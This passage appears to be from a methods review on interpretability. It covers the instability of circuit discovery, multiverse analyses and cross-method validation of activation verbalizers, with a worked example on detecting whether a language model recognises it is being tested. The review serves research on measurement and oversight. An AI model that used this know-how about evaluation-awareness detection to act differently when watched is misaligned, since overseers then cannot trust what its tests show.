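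The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's total. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, although two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

These circuits aren't simply spare copies of each other, like A and B. When the researchers removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though the rest of the model still contained 93% of the second circuit's connections. Either the few shared connections are important, or other parts of the model interfere once the first circuit is gone. The experiment shows that each circuit can do the task on its own. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that the model normally runs several such mechanisms side by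 side, because their search was free to pick any combination of connections that worked.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied individual neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but Yavuz got a model to answer Simba, the main character, by overwriting the activations of 12 selected neurons with their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons and repeated the procedure for other questions of the same type.

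Two subsets with no neurons in common could often each change the answer. Among questions where the full group changed the answer, this happened for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. It was more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 questions, against 4 of 13 otherwise), though Yavuz chose the cutoff for a slight preference after seeing some of the data. If this pattern holds, some of the apparent redundancy only means that the model's answer was easy to change.

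### How the settings change a circuit

So far, the alternatives appeared because researchers looked for them. They can also appear by accident, when two researchers make different choices about details.

One such choice is how to switch a component off. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a smaller Qwen model that affected its answers to multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other questions about capitals had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so the model needed their signal, but it carried little information about any particular city. Both results are correct, but a researcher who used only the first method might wrongly conclude that the neurons store facts about capitals, an example of the fourth kind of error. Miller, Chughtai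 and Saunders (2024) had already found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that such seemingly minor changes strongly affect how well a circuit appears to reproduce the model's behaviour.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced the instability through each stage of circuit discovery. They first calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 on each prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean, so a connection can matter much more for one prompt than for another. Exact calculation is too slow for most uses, so researchers usually rely on a fast approximation. With one common approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

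They then looked at whole circuits in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Overlap here means the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| What changed between runs | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same set, with repeats | 0.56 |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

The first figure may be low partly because resampling with repeats leaves out about a third of the prompts each time. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit needs an overlap of at least 0.8 under such resampling to be called stable. The average circuit here didn't reach that threshold.

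Changing the settings had a much larger effect. On a task where the model must complete a year with a later one, two versions of the same discovery method gave circuits with 28 and 10 connections. They shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of examples, so the fit gave no reason to prefer either. On indirect object identification, the overlap fell to 0.071, but those circuits disagreed with the model on about 70% of examples, so they provide little evidence about whether the behaviour has several good explanations.

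Méloux and colleagues point out that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability. Some of it may be noise that better estimates would remove.

### 15,840 combinations of settings

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) tested how often such choices change the conclusion a reader would draw. Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment, which used GPT-2 small and, again, the indirect object identification task. The experiment varied seven things: the discovery method, the way of switching components off, the source of replacement activations, the measure of success, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation.

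One discovery method crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short claim about where in the model the behaviour arises (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread. The claims were written in the style of the documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems.

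If n(c) combinations give claim c and N is the total, the probability that two random combinations disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n(c)(n(c) − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The result was 73.2%, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine possible claims. The most common claim, at 41% of combinations, was that the behaviour is widely spread and mainly in the early layers. The second most common, at 28%, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in the late layers.

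Two combinations of analysis choices still disagreed 59.4% of the time when they used the same measure of success, and more than 70% of the time when they shared any other single choice. Using the same random sample of prompts made almost no difference (73.1%), so an error bar based on resampling the prompts would have missed nearly all of this disagreement.

#### The effect of circuit size

Much of the 73.2% disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and large circuits naturally look more spread out than small ones. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. It was 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the discovered circuits do carry information about the model.

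The results behind these averages differ widely, though. The next table uses the full claim, for which discovered circuits average 27.5% and random circuits of equal size average 42.3%.

| Connections in the circuit | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

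Nearly nine-tenths of the equal-size pairs come from the top and bottom rows, so the 27% is mostly an average of 45% and zero. A random circuit with thousands of connections touches every component of the model and so always produces the same claim, which means the zeros aren't a sign of reliability. Between these extremes, discovered circuits of equal size still disagree about half the time.

The figures also depend on which combinations Mahale included and on his decision to count them all equally, although researchers would consider some much more sensible than others. One measure of success accounted for 52% of the surviving circuits, because the threshold rule rejected most circuits under the other three. The study covers one small model and one task, and he had registered but not yet run a replication on a second model. The 73.2% therefore doesn't show how often interpretability researchers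 in general would disagree.

### The same mechanism in different words?

Two circuits can have different connections and still carry out the same computation. If the circuits found by different analyses do this, much of the disagreement between them would be harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this view.

The researchers used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of random words whose first five words appear again at the end, and must produce the word that followed them the first time. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with the same method. The circuits differed a good deal. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had an average overlap of only 0.37, but two extractions from the same band overlapped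 hardly more, at 0.39.

The researchers then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits did:

- They started from the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one band. The additions helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- In the four larger models, connections shared by at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the smaller shared core lacked.
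- They moved activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the moved activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as within a band.

To check that the tests do not always give the result "same mechanism," the study also trained small models to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorized table, depending on the first token. Separate experiments confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, the circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

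#### What each study measured

Mahale anticipated this objection and argues that if his circuits were interchangeable, they should get the same examples right and wrong. They agreed on 60% of examples, almost exactly what would be expected by chance given their accuracies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

The low kappa is weak evidence for the smallest circuits, which make up a third of the total. They were right on about 51% of examples, which is close to guessing, and two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero whatever the model does. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the more accurate circuits. That is stronger evidence, but it only shows that those circuits made different mistakes.

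Makou and colleagues report a similar measure that looks much better, with their circuits agreeing on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. But these circuits were right on 88% to 96% of examples on average, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The high agreement therefore doesn't contradict the low kappa, and any evidence for a single mechanism has to come from the three transfer tests.

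Those tests are convincing for the changes they cover. But Makou and colleagues mainly changed the words in the prompts and kept the method fixed, while most of the disagreement in Mahale's study came from changing the method. In both studies, a new sample of prompts made little practical difference.

Makou and colleagues also ran a faster discovery method from the family that Mahale used, and the result suggests that changing the method is more serious. In the four larger models, its circuits were right on only 2% to 15% of examples when they had as many connections as the original circuits, and they needed two to five times as many connections to reach about half of the full model's accuracy. A circuit that doesn't work can't be another description of the mechanism in one that does. Much of the disagreement in the larger grid may therefore come from settings that find poor circuits, not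 from several good explanations.

Different circuits can also reflect real differences between examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task can fail to reproduce the model's behaviour on another. It proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them before looking for a circuit in each group.

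Researchers could choose between these accounts by running transfer tests on only the accurate circuits from a grid like Mahale's. Neither study did this. Even if the circuits were interchangeable, a report that placed the behaviour in the early layers would still mislead readers when an equally good analysis would have placed it in the late ones.

### Which parts apply to verbalizers

The logic of the two-pathway example applies to any explanation, including one in words. The cat-and-dog code for natural language autoencoders is also a case of non-identifiability, since both versions receive the same reward. Verbalizers probably make the problem worse, because there are far more possible sentences than circuits, and most studies test the sentences with few interventions on the target model. Steering with an edited explanation adds a test like the one that distinguished circuit A from circuit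 B, provided that unrelated edits don't have the same effect.

Verbalizers have another source of error, because their sentences can come from the verbalizer's own processing, as Denamganaï also concludes. Circuits don't have this problem, since even a badly chosen circuit consists of real connections in the target model.

Individual choices of training data, question wording and layer have also changed verbalizers' results. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compared six layers of Qwen3-4B and found a mild but consistent advantage for middle-to-late layers. But these studies mostly measure how the score changes, and seldom measure how often two reasonable set-ups would lead a reader to opposite conclusions about the same model.

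No verbalizer study seems to have tested every combination of these choices, so nobody knows whether the disagreement would be closer to 27% or 73%, or outside that range. Sampling an oracle several times isn't a way to find out, because the oracle, the layer and the question stay the same. In the circuit study, changing only the random sample of prompts revealed almost none of the disagreement.

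The same-mechanism objection is untested for verbalizers too. For example, the oracle and the NLA that Denamganaï compared may have described different aspects of one underlying state. Researchers can check circuits directly by running one circuit on another's examples. Because verbal descriptions can't be run, researchers would have to turn each one into a prediction about what the target model will do and see whether the predictions agree.

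## How can a study test whether its finding holds across methods?

A cross-method test checks one claim with several methods on the same examples and scores the answers against baselines. Researchers can compare two verbal descriptions by turning both into answers to the same question about the same prompts. Psychologists worked out much of the logic in the 1950s, when they had a similar problem. Nobody can observe a trait such as honesty directly, and scores on an honesty test may depend more on the test's format than on the person taking it.

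### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called every psychological test a "trait-method unit" because its score depends partly on the trait and partly on the way of measuring it, such as a questionnaire or ratings by classmates. A researcher with only one method can't separate the two. They therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to tabulate all the correlations between the results.

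Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait give similar results. Discriminant validity means that a measure of one trait doesn't correlate too strongly with measures of other traits. Suppose students fill out a questionnaire on honesty, and their classmates rate them on both honesty and courtesy. The two measures of honesty should correlate more strongly with each other than the questionnaire does with the courtesy ratings. Ideally, they should also correlate more strongly than the classmates' honesty ratings do with their courtesy ratings.

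One of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, fails badly. Classmates rated each child's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The classmates had probably formed one overall impression of each child, which influenced every rating. Someone who saw only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that honest children are usually courteous.

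In a study of verbalizers, prompts replace the children. The trait is a property of the target model's state, such as whether it represents the prompt as a test. The method is the whole measuring procedure: the verbalizer, the layer it reads, the question, and the judge that scores the answer.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* includes a simple discriminant check. It used a set of fine-tuned models, each with its own target word, and counted how often each word appeared in the explanations for each model. Most words rarely appeared in explanations for the wrong model, but for Qwen 2.5 7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations for models with other target words. A high hit rate on the "book" model is therefore weak evidence that the verbalizer detected anything.

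Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used the same logic in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* to find a problem with BBQ, a well-known benchmark for social bias. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and the accuracy score treats both errors alike.

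### A procedure for a small team

Suppose a team suspects that a model recognises when someone is testing it. It could proceed as follows:

1. State the claim without naming a method, and include a result that would count against it.
2. Fix the prompts, the question, the scoring rule and the threshold before the main run.
3. Choose at least two methods with different inputs and training.
4. Run them all on the same prompts, along with a text-only baseline and null conditions.
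5. Measure how far the methods agree beyond chance, then repeat the calculation with the text-only reader's answers held fixed.
6. Intervene on the prompts or the activations.
7. Repeat the test on held-out prompts and a second model.

A study should state its finding as a claim about the model, so that any method could support or contradict it. For example, it could claim that "the model treats some prompts as tests and would respond differently if they didn't look like tests" rather than that "the NLA detects evaluation awareness", which is a claim about a tool. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends naming the exact quantity that would answer the question. It distinguishes claims about correlations, claims about the average effect of an intervention, and claims about what would have happened in one particular case.

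Many papers blur these levels. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. In a typical case, a paper reports a probing result as the model "encoding" a property. The figure is rough, because the main labels, from Claude Opus 4.5, put the share at 53.5%, while an automated rerun with the same model gave 41.9%. It also measures only how the papers word their claims, not whether their findings are correct.

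The team collects 200 prompts: 50 harmful requests from safety tests, 50 harmless test questions, and 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests from real users. If all the test prompts were harmful and all the real requests harmless, a method that only detected harm would seem to detect tests. Campbell and Fiske similarly recommend including traits that the researcher expects to be independent.

Even a simple question to an oracle requires choosing many settings. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, using activations from three depths, with and without an instruction to answer in one word. That makes six versions, even after averaging over the order of the options. A team should choose among such versions on a separate pilot set.

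A study should also register a threshold that accounts for uncertainty. Mahale, for example, decided in advance that disagreement between circuit analyses would count as important only if the whole 95% interval lay above 20%. The interval was 72.5% to 73.8%.

An NLA and an activation oracle are a reasonable pair of methods to compare, because they differ in both input and training. A linear probe would add a method that generates no text. The logit lens is also easy to add because it needs no training. It applies the model's own final output step to an earlier activation and lists the most likely tokens.

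**The comparison on the same items.** Denamganaï provides a good template that used fewer than 100 conversations for each of two models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true account and several fluent rivals, each with one or two claims changed. A judge then ranked these accounts using only the NLA's explanation, only the oracle's answer, only the logit lens's tokens or only the transcript. To allow for accounts that sounded true or false without any evidence, Denamganaï also scored the judge with evidence from the wrong conversations. This gives a floor, and the measure of success is

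gain = (score − floor) / (perfect score − floor)

The judge's gain was 92% to 100% with the transcript. With the NLA's explanation, it was 12% on Qwen 2.5 7B and about 25% on Gemma 3 12B. It was 19% with the oracle's answers and at most 7% with the logit lens.

The results depended heavily on the choice of wrong answers. On Qwen, when the wrong answers described other conversations, readers of the explanation or the activation had gains of 58% to 74%. The explanations identified the conversation but contained too little reliable detail to rule out a similar wrong answer. A team that used only unrelated wrong answers would have overestimated every method.

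### Is the agreement more than chance?

In the team's main run, the NLA's explanations count as a "yes" (the model takes the prompt to be a test) on 60 of the 200 prompts, and the oracle answers yes on 50. These totals don't show whether the two methods flag the same prompts. The table gives two possibilities.

| Shared yeses | Only the NLA | Only the oracle | Neither | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
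|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45 | 35 | 105 | 60% | 0 |
| 35 | 25 | 15 | 125 | 80% | 0.5 |

Agreement of 60% may sound respectable, but it is exactly what chance would produce. The NLA gives a yes on 30% of prompts and the oracle on 25%. If their answers were unrelated, both would give a yes on 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of prompts and both a no on 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, for a total of 60%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the methods cover:

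κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 35 shared yeses, kappa is (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.5. The 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.63, so the agreement is clearly better than chance. Kappa can't reach 1 because the methods give different numbers of yeses. Its maximum is 0.875, which would occur if the NLA flagged all 50 of the oracle's prompts and ten more.

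This dependence on the number of yeses can be misleading. If the oracle had the tendency to answer no that Bauer and colleagues found, and never answered yes, kappa would be 0 whatever the activations contained. The team can avoid this by correlating the two methods' underlying scores instead of counting yeses. The *Model Organism* study, for example, compared the scores its oracle gave to the words "evaluation" and "deployment".

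Researchers also need to check whether methods agree on each property, not just whether their overall descriptions are similar. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) used two text-analysis tools to produce psychological profiles of the writers of online posts. The two profiles of a post had an average correlation of 0.71, but the tools' scores for a single trait across posts had an average correlation of only 0.06.

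The paper attributes the low figure to differences in calibration, but this is doubtful because a correlation doesn't change when one tool gives higher scores or uses a wider scale. A more likely explanation is that both tools give some traits high scores in almost every post, so even profiles of different posts would look alike. Two verbalizers could appear to agree for the same reason if both usually mention, for example, the format of the conversation.

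The team can also use its four types of prompt for a discriminant check, by asking both methods whether each request is harmful. Suppose the NLA's answers about tests correlate at 0.50 with the oracle's answers about tests, and at 0.45 with the oracle's answers about harm. The methods converge, but they barely distinguish tests from harmful requests, so they may mostly be agreeing about harm.

### Holding the text-only reader's answers fixed

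Even a kappa of 0.5 may reflect only the visible text. Suppose a text-only reader answers yes on 80 of the 200 prompts, including 56 of the NLA's 60 yeses and all 50 of the oracle's. The team then looks separately at the prompts where the reader answered yes and those where it answered no.

| Text-only reader | Prompts | Both methods yes | Only the NLA | Only the oracle | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
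| Yes | 80 | 35 | 21 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| No | 120 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 116 | 0 |

Among the 80 flagged prompts, the NLA gives a yes on 56 and the oracle on 50. If their answers were unrelated, we would expect 56 × 50 / 80 = 35 shared yeses, which is the number observed. Among the other 120 prompts, the oracle never gives a yes, so the two methods share none. All the agreement beyond chance came from both methods' tendency to give a yes on prompts that look like tests.

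In general, the number of shared yeses to expect once the reader's answers are fixed is

Σ a(g) · b(g) / n(g)

where g is a group of prompts with the same answer from the reader, n(g) is the size of the group, and a(g) and b(g) are the two methods' yeses within it. With a different reader, the agreement could have survived. If the reader's 80 prompts had included only 40 of the NLA's yeses and 35 of the oracle's, the expected number would be 17.5 + 2.5 = 20. The observed 35 would then be more than five standard deviations too high.

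The team can test such a difference by shuffling one method's answers within each group thousands of times and counting how often they share at least as many yeses with the other method's answers as they did before shuffling. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used this approach to check whether language models that judge text make the same mistakes merely because some items are hard. Kohli shuffled the nine judges' errors within groups of items of similar difficulty. The average correlation between judges was 0.39 before shuffling and 0.06 after it, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came close to 0.39. Difficulty, at least as measured by three broad groups, did not explain the shared errors.

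This test is weaker when the groups are broad. If a text-only reader answers just yes or no, the prompts in each group still differ in many ways, and both methods might respond to those differences. Asking the reader for a probability and sorting the prompts into five or ten groups makes the test stricter. Using two readers also helps. A strong model from another developer will notice cues that a small model misses. A plain copy of the target model is useful as the second reader because the NLA and the oracle both started as copies of the target and may interpret an ambiguous prompt in the same way.

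The test can also be too strict. If the model takes a prompt for a test whenever the prompt looks like one, two accurate methods will show little agreement after the adjustment. A kappa of 0 in both groups therefore means only that the methods haven't shown any access to the model beyond its text. Their answers could still be true.

### Why related methods can agree on the same mistake

Campbell and Fiske argue that agreement between two very similar methods shows reliability, while agreement between very different ones is evidence of validity. Asking the same oracle ten times therefore tests reliability. Agreement between an NLA and an oracle built from the same model falls somewhere between the two.

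In Kohli's study, nine language models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had already labelled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula for several questions about one story applies to judges too, so the nine models provided as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

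Adding more judges of the same sort hardly helps. Using the same kind of calculation, Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes from 32 models on similar tasks. They also found that replacing at most two members of a small panel could improve its accuracy slightly and its diversity substantially, even though the models they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. A team choosing a third method may likewise gain more from a mediocre probe than from a second excellent oracle.

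These numbers come from models that judge text, so they don't measure how correlated verbalizers' errors are. If that correlation were also 0.39, three methods would provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. A team could estimate the correlation by running its methods on models with planted secrets, where it knows which answers are wrong. Errors on natural behaviour may be correlated differently, though.

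Scoring can also create agreement. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if both used a language model as a judge, whether or not they were meant to measure the same concept. (When they divided the other scoring formats into finer categories, a shared concept also mattered, but only about half as much as a shared format.) If one judge model converts both the NLA's and the oracle's text into yes or no, its biases affect both sets of results. This makes it even more important to check the judge against human labels, and the people who label the explanations shouldn't know which method produced them.

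### When disagreement doesn't refute the finding

Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons why two methods fail to converge: neither method measures the trait, one of them doesn't, or the trait is not a single thing. All three can apply to verbalizers. The NLA and the oracle might both fail to detect test recognition, the oracle might be describing its own prompt, or "recognising a test" might cover several states that different methods detect.

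*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* illustrates the last possibility. It trained probes to separate evaluation from deployment in the activations of six models, and had a judge rate how clearly each model mentioned a test in 3,000 samples of its output. The probes often found a distinction that the models rarely mentioned, so the two methods would often disagree on individual prompts. But models with a clearer internal distinction tended to mention tests more often, so the methods agreed to some extent about which models were more aware. Because a state can be present without being mentioned, the disagreement on individual prompts doesn't count against either measurement.

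Research on feature attribution, which assigns each part of an input a share of the responsibility for a model's output, has a similar problem. Methods that people treat as interchangeable often rank the parts of an input quite differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that this is informative only if the methods try to compute the same quantity, and proposes checking that before reporting a disagreement. For verbalizers, the equivalent checks would be:

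- Do both methods answer the same question, about the same unit (a token, a prompt or a whole conversation)?
- Do they read the same layer and the same tokens?
- How often does each method contradict itself when the team samples it again?
- Can each method detect the property in a model where the team has planted it?

If the answers match or the team can allow for the differences, any remaining disagreement comes from the methods themselves. Otherwise, the team should first move the oracle to the NLA's layer, if the oracle was trained on that layer, or ask both about the same tokens.

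Researchers can also use "the methods measure different things" as an excuse to defend any result. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) points out that if methods measure different things, a result from one of them can't support a general claim. A team that explains away the oracle's negative answers with this argument therefore has to narrow its claim. It could say that the NLA's descriptions mention tests, but not that the model recognises tests.

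### Changing the prompts or the activations

Agreement between methods is still a correlation. If the team's claim is right, the model will respond differently when a prompt stops looking like a test. The most direct check is to rewrite each prompt to remove the signs of a test, such as implausible names or a rigid answer format. As a control, the team also makes an equally large change to something irrelevant. It then collects several responses to each version.

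This test also needs a comparison with the text-only reader. Suppose that removing the signs changes the response on 14 of the 35 prompts that both methods flagged (40%), while the control edits change almost nothing. Suppose that removing them also changes the response on four of the nine prompts that only the text-only reader flagged (44%). The rates are similar, so the methods have not helped to predict which responses would change, although the first result alone would seem to support them. Nine prompts are too few to be confident of this, since the 95% interval for 4 out of 9 runs from about 14% to 79%. The team would need many more prompts on which the reader and the methods disagree, and it can use the pilot to estimate how many prompts to collect in total.

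Researchers can test both verbalization methods at once by intervening on the model's activations. They add a vector that pushes the model towards recognising that it is being tested, then check whether both methods produce more "yes" answers and whether the model's responses change. As a control, they add a vector of the same length for an unrelated concept.

Interventions that change a model's activations need a measure of side effects. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used probes, sparse autoencoders and two versions of the logit lens to change the output of four models on 210 open-ended prompts. If a feature is supposed to represent Paris, for example, strengthening it should produce more references to Paris. They compared the methods using equal-sized changes to the activations, because the same strength setting means something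 different in each method. They also measured whether the text remained coherent.

The success of steering varied with the feature and the model, and it often made the text less coherent. Asking for the change in the prompt worked better. A vector that changes a model's refusals only by making its output incoherent is poor evidence about what the model recognises. Joshi and colleagues add that even steering that keeps the text coherent shows only that the vector can control the behaviour. The model may not use that direction without intervention.

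### Methods, prompts, tasks and models

A finding that holds across methods may still fail on other prompts or in another model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) considers when a mechanism found in one model is likely to exist in another, and lists five ways in which two models' mechanisms can correspond. They can perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, have the same position in the model, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight or activation space.

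Trott tested two of these on attention heads that focus on the previous token. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. The study used four small Pythia models, each trained nine times with only the random seed changed. Strong previous-token heads appeared at around 1,000 training steps in models of every size, but their layer varied between runs. The claim that these heads appear early in training therefore generalised well across the models, but a claim that they are in a specific layer, such as layer 3, did not.

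Trott's five correspondences all concern different models. Trott mentions prompts only as a possible addition and doesn't discuss whether findings generalise across methods. But the study does include a small example. When Trott replaced the measure of attention to the previous token with a ratio, the results about timing stayed essentially the same, but the results about position changed.

For the team's claim, there are four separate questions:

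- **Methods:** does another method give the same result on the same prompts and model?
- **Prompts:** does the result hold for new prompts of the same four types?
- **Tasks:** does it hold in a different situation, such as a long coding session instead of single questions?
- **Models:** does it hold for another model?

A positive answer to one of these questions doesn't imply a positive answer to the others. For example, agreement among three methods on single-question prompts provides no evidence about coding sessions.

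The effect of changing the method can also depend on the model. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* reports that changing the explanation method altered the measured stability of one image classifier's explanations by only 1.3%, while another's fell by 17.3%. Methods that agree on one model may therefore disagree on the next, so a team that adds a second model should test all its methods on it. With two methods, two sets of prompts and two models, this requires eight runs, plus baselines.

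### What each outcome allows a team to say

The table applies to the claim that a model recognises tests. Each row assumes enough prompts for a reasonably narrow confidence interval.

| Outcome | What the team can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One method gives yeses, with no comparison | This method flagged 60 of these 200 prompts | Whether the model recognises any of them as tests |
| Two methods agree, but not once the text-only reader's answers are fixed | Both methods flag prompts that look like tests to a reader | Whether they add anything to the text |
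| They agree beyond the text-only reader and the null conditions | Both methods report something that these baselines don't reproduce | Whether the model uses it, and whether the methods share an error |
| Removing the signs of a test also changes the responses, more than control edits do and mainly on the prompts that the methods flag | Signs of a test affect the model's responses, and the methods help to predict where | Whether the methods describe the actual mechanism |
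| The whole result repeats on new prompts and a second model | The finding holds for these two models and these types of prompt | Other tasks and other models |
| The methods disagree about different questions or layers | The methods gave different answers to different questions | Whether either result contradicts the other |
| They disagree about the same question and layer, although both detect a planted version | The result depends on the method | Which method, if either, is right |
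| Neither finds anything, although both detect a planted version | These methods found no sign of test recognition | Whether a weaker or different form is present |

In the worked example, the team can conclude only that both methods flag prompts that look like tests, because the reader's 80 prompts accounted for all the agreement. The 35 shared yeses and kappa of 0.5 are not enough to show that the model knows when it is being tested. The team would also need separate evidence to call the methods independent, since both started as copies of the same model.

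## What do these failures change for research, safety assessments and regulation?

The team in that example could still publish the modest result that two methods flag the prompts that look like tests. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs a stronger claim, and so does a company documenting its system for a regulator.

### Research

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers who present a finding about a model to explicitly report the null conditions they tested it against, its uncertainty and its scope. The paper's formal framework also describes every study by its questions, its allowed explanations and its measure of error. According to the paper, researchers don't need to write these out, but they should be able to say what they chose if asked.

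Uncertainty here includes how the result changes with the sample of prompts, the random seed, the dataset, the model checkpoint and the choices made in the analysis. Stating the scope means saying whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, what it assumes, and which alternative explanations remain. If researchers considered only a few candidate explanations, readers need to know about that assumption. For example, an oracle that must answer "evaluation" or "deployment" can't report that the target model represents neither.

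Most of these checks take little computation. Researchers can test a method on an existing model without retraining it, and they can reuse saved activations when they resample the prompts. Rotating the activations or shuffling the labels adds very little. But adopting these checks would change common practice, since four of the ten human projects that MechEvalAgent reviewed did not adequately address statistical significance.

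#### Four rival views

Some researchers expect better methods to solve the problem. The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are statistical fixes that researchers introduced one method at a time. This reply is only partly convincing, because Bauer and colleagues greatly improved their activation oracles through better training questions and other engineering changes, which are not statistical fixes. But they still needed a chance level and repeated training runs to show that the new oracles were better.

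A second group, the realists, holds that a network runs one particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. The paper doesn't dispute this, but points out that finding the algorithm requires evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives, which is the identifiability problem again. Realists therefore have as much reason as anyone to report the alternatives their evidence doesn't rule out.

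Researchers can also choose between explanations by simplicity, which the paper accepts as a legitimate restriction. However, this often leaves several candidates, and it can't distinguish between two interchangeable pathways. For verbal descriptions, preferring simplicity could even lead researchers to the wrong candidate, because a vague sentence is simpler than a correct account of a particular mistake.

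The last view is that explanations should be judged by their practical usefulness, so one that lets researchers steer a model works. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, reply that someone still has to define what steering well means and check that the benchmark resembles real use. *The Dead Salmons* adds that a test of usefulness without a null condition can also produce false findings. In oakhu and Greenblatt's mathematics experiment, for example, steering with edited explanations looked useful until they compared it with vectors from other problems.

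#### Exploratory, small and negative projects

The paper exempts exploratory work because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. It also exempts studies of what human users understand, and systems that don't fit its causal framework. The exemption for exploratory work seems right, provided that researchers treat the output as a hypothesis to test. When Claude Opus 4.6 replied in the wrong language, for example, faulty training data confirmed the cause that the NLA had suggested, so the NLA's output didn't have to meet the standard of proof by itself. The exemption should end when a paper presents its hypothesis as a finding about the model.

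A small project can often contribute by adding a comparison that an earlier study lacked. For example, anyone with the published prompts and results can run a text-only reader, and testing even a few dozen prompts may change how others should interpret the original finding.

Pooling small studies can also give stronger evidence. In the invented comparison, a method flagged 12 of 40 test prompts and 6 of 40 everyday prompts, with a p-value of about 0.18. If five teams each got these counts on new prompts, the total would be 60 of 200 against 30 of 200. The p-value would then be about 0.0005, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 7 to 23 percentage points. Pooling works only if the teams ask the same question in the same way and all five publish their results, including any that find no difference.

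A negative result is useful too, if the team shows that its method can detect a planted version of the property and reports how large an effect the method could have missed.

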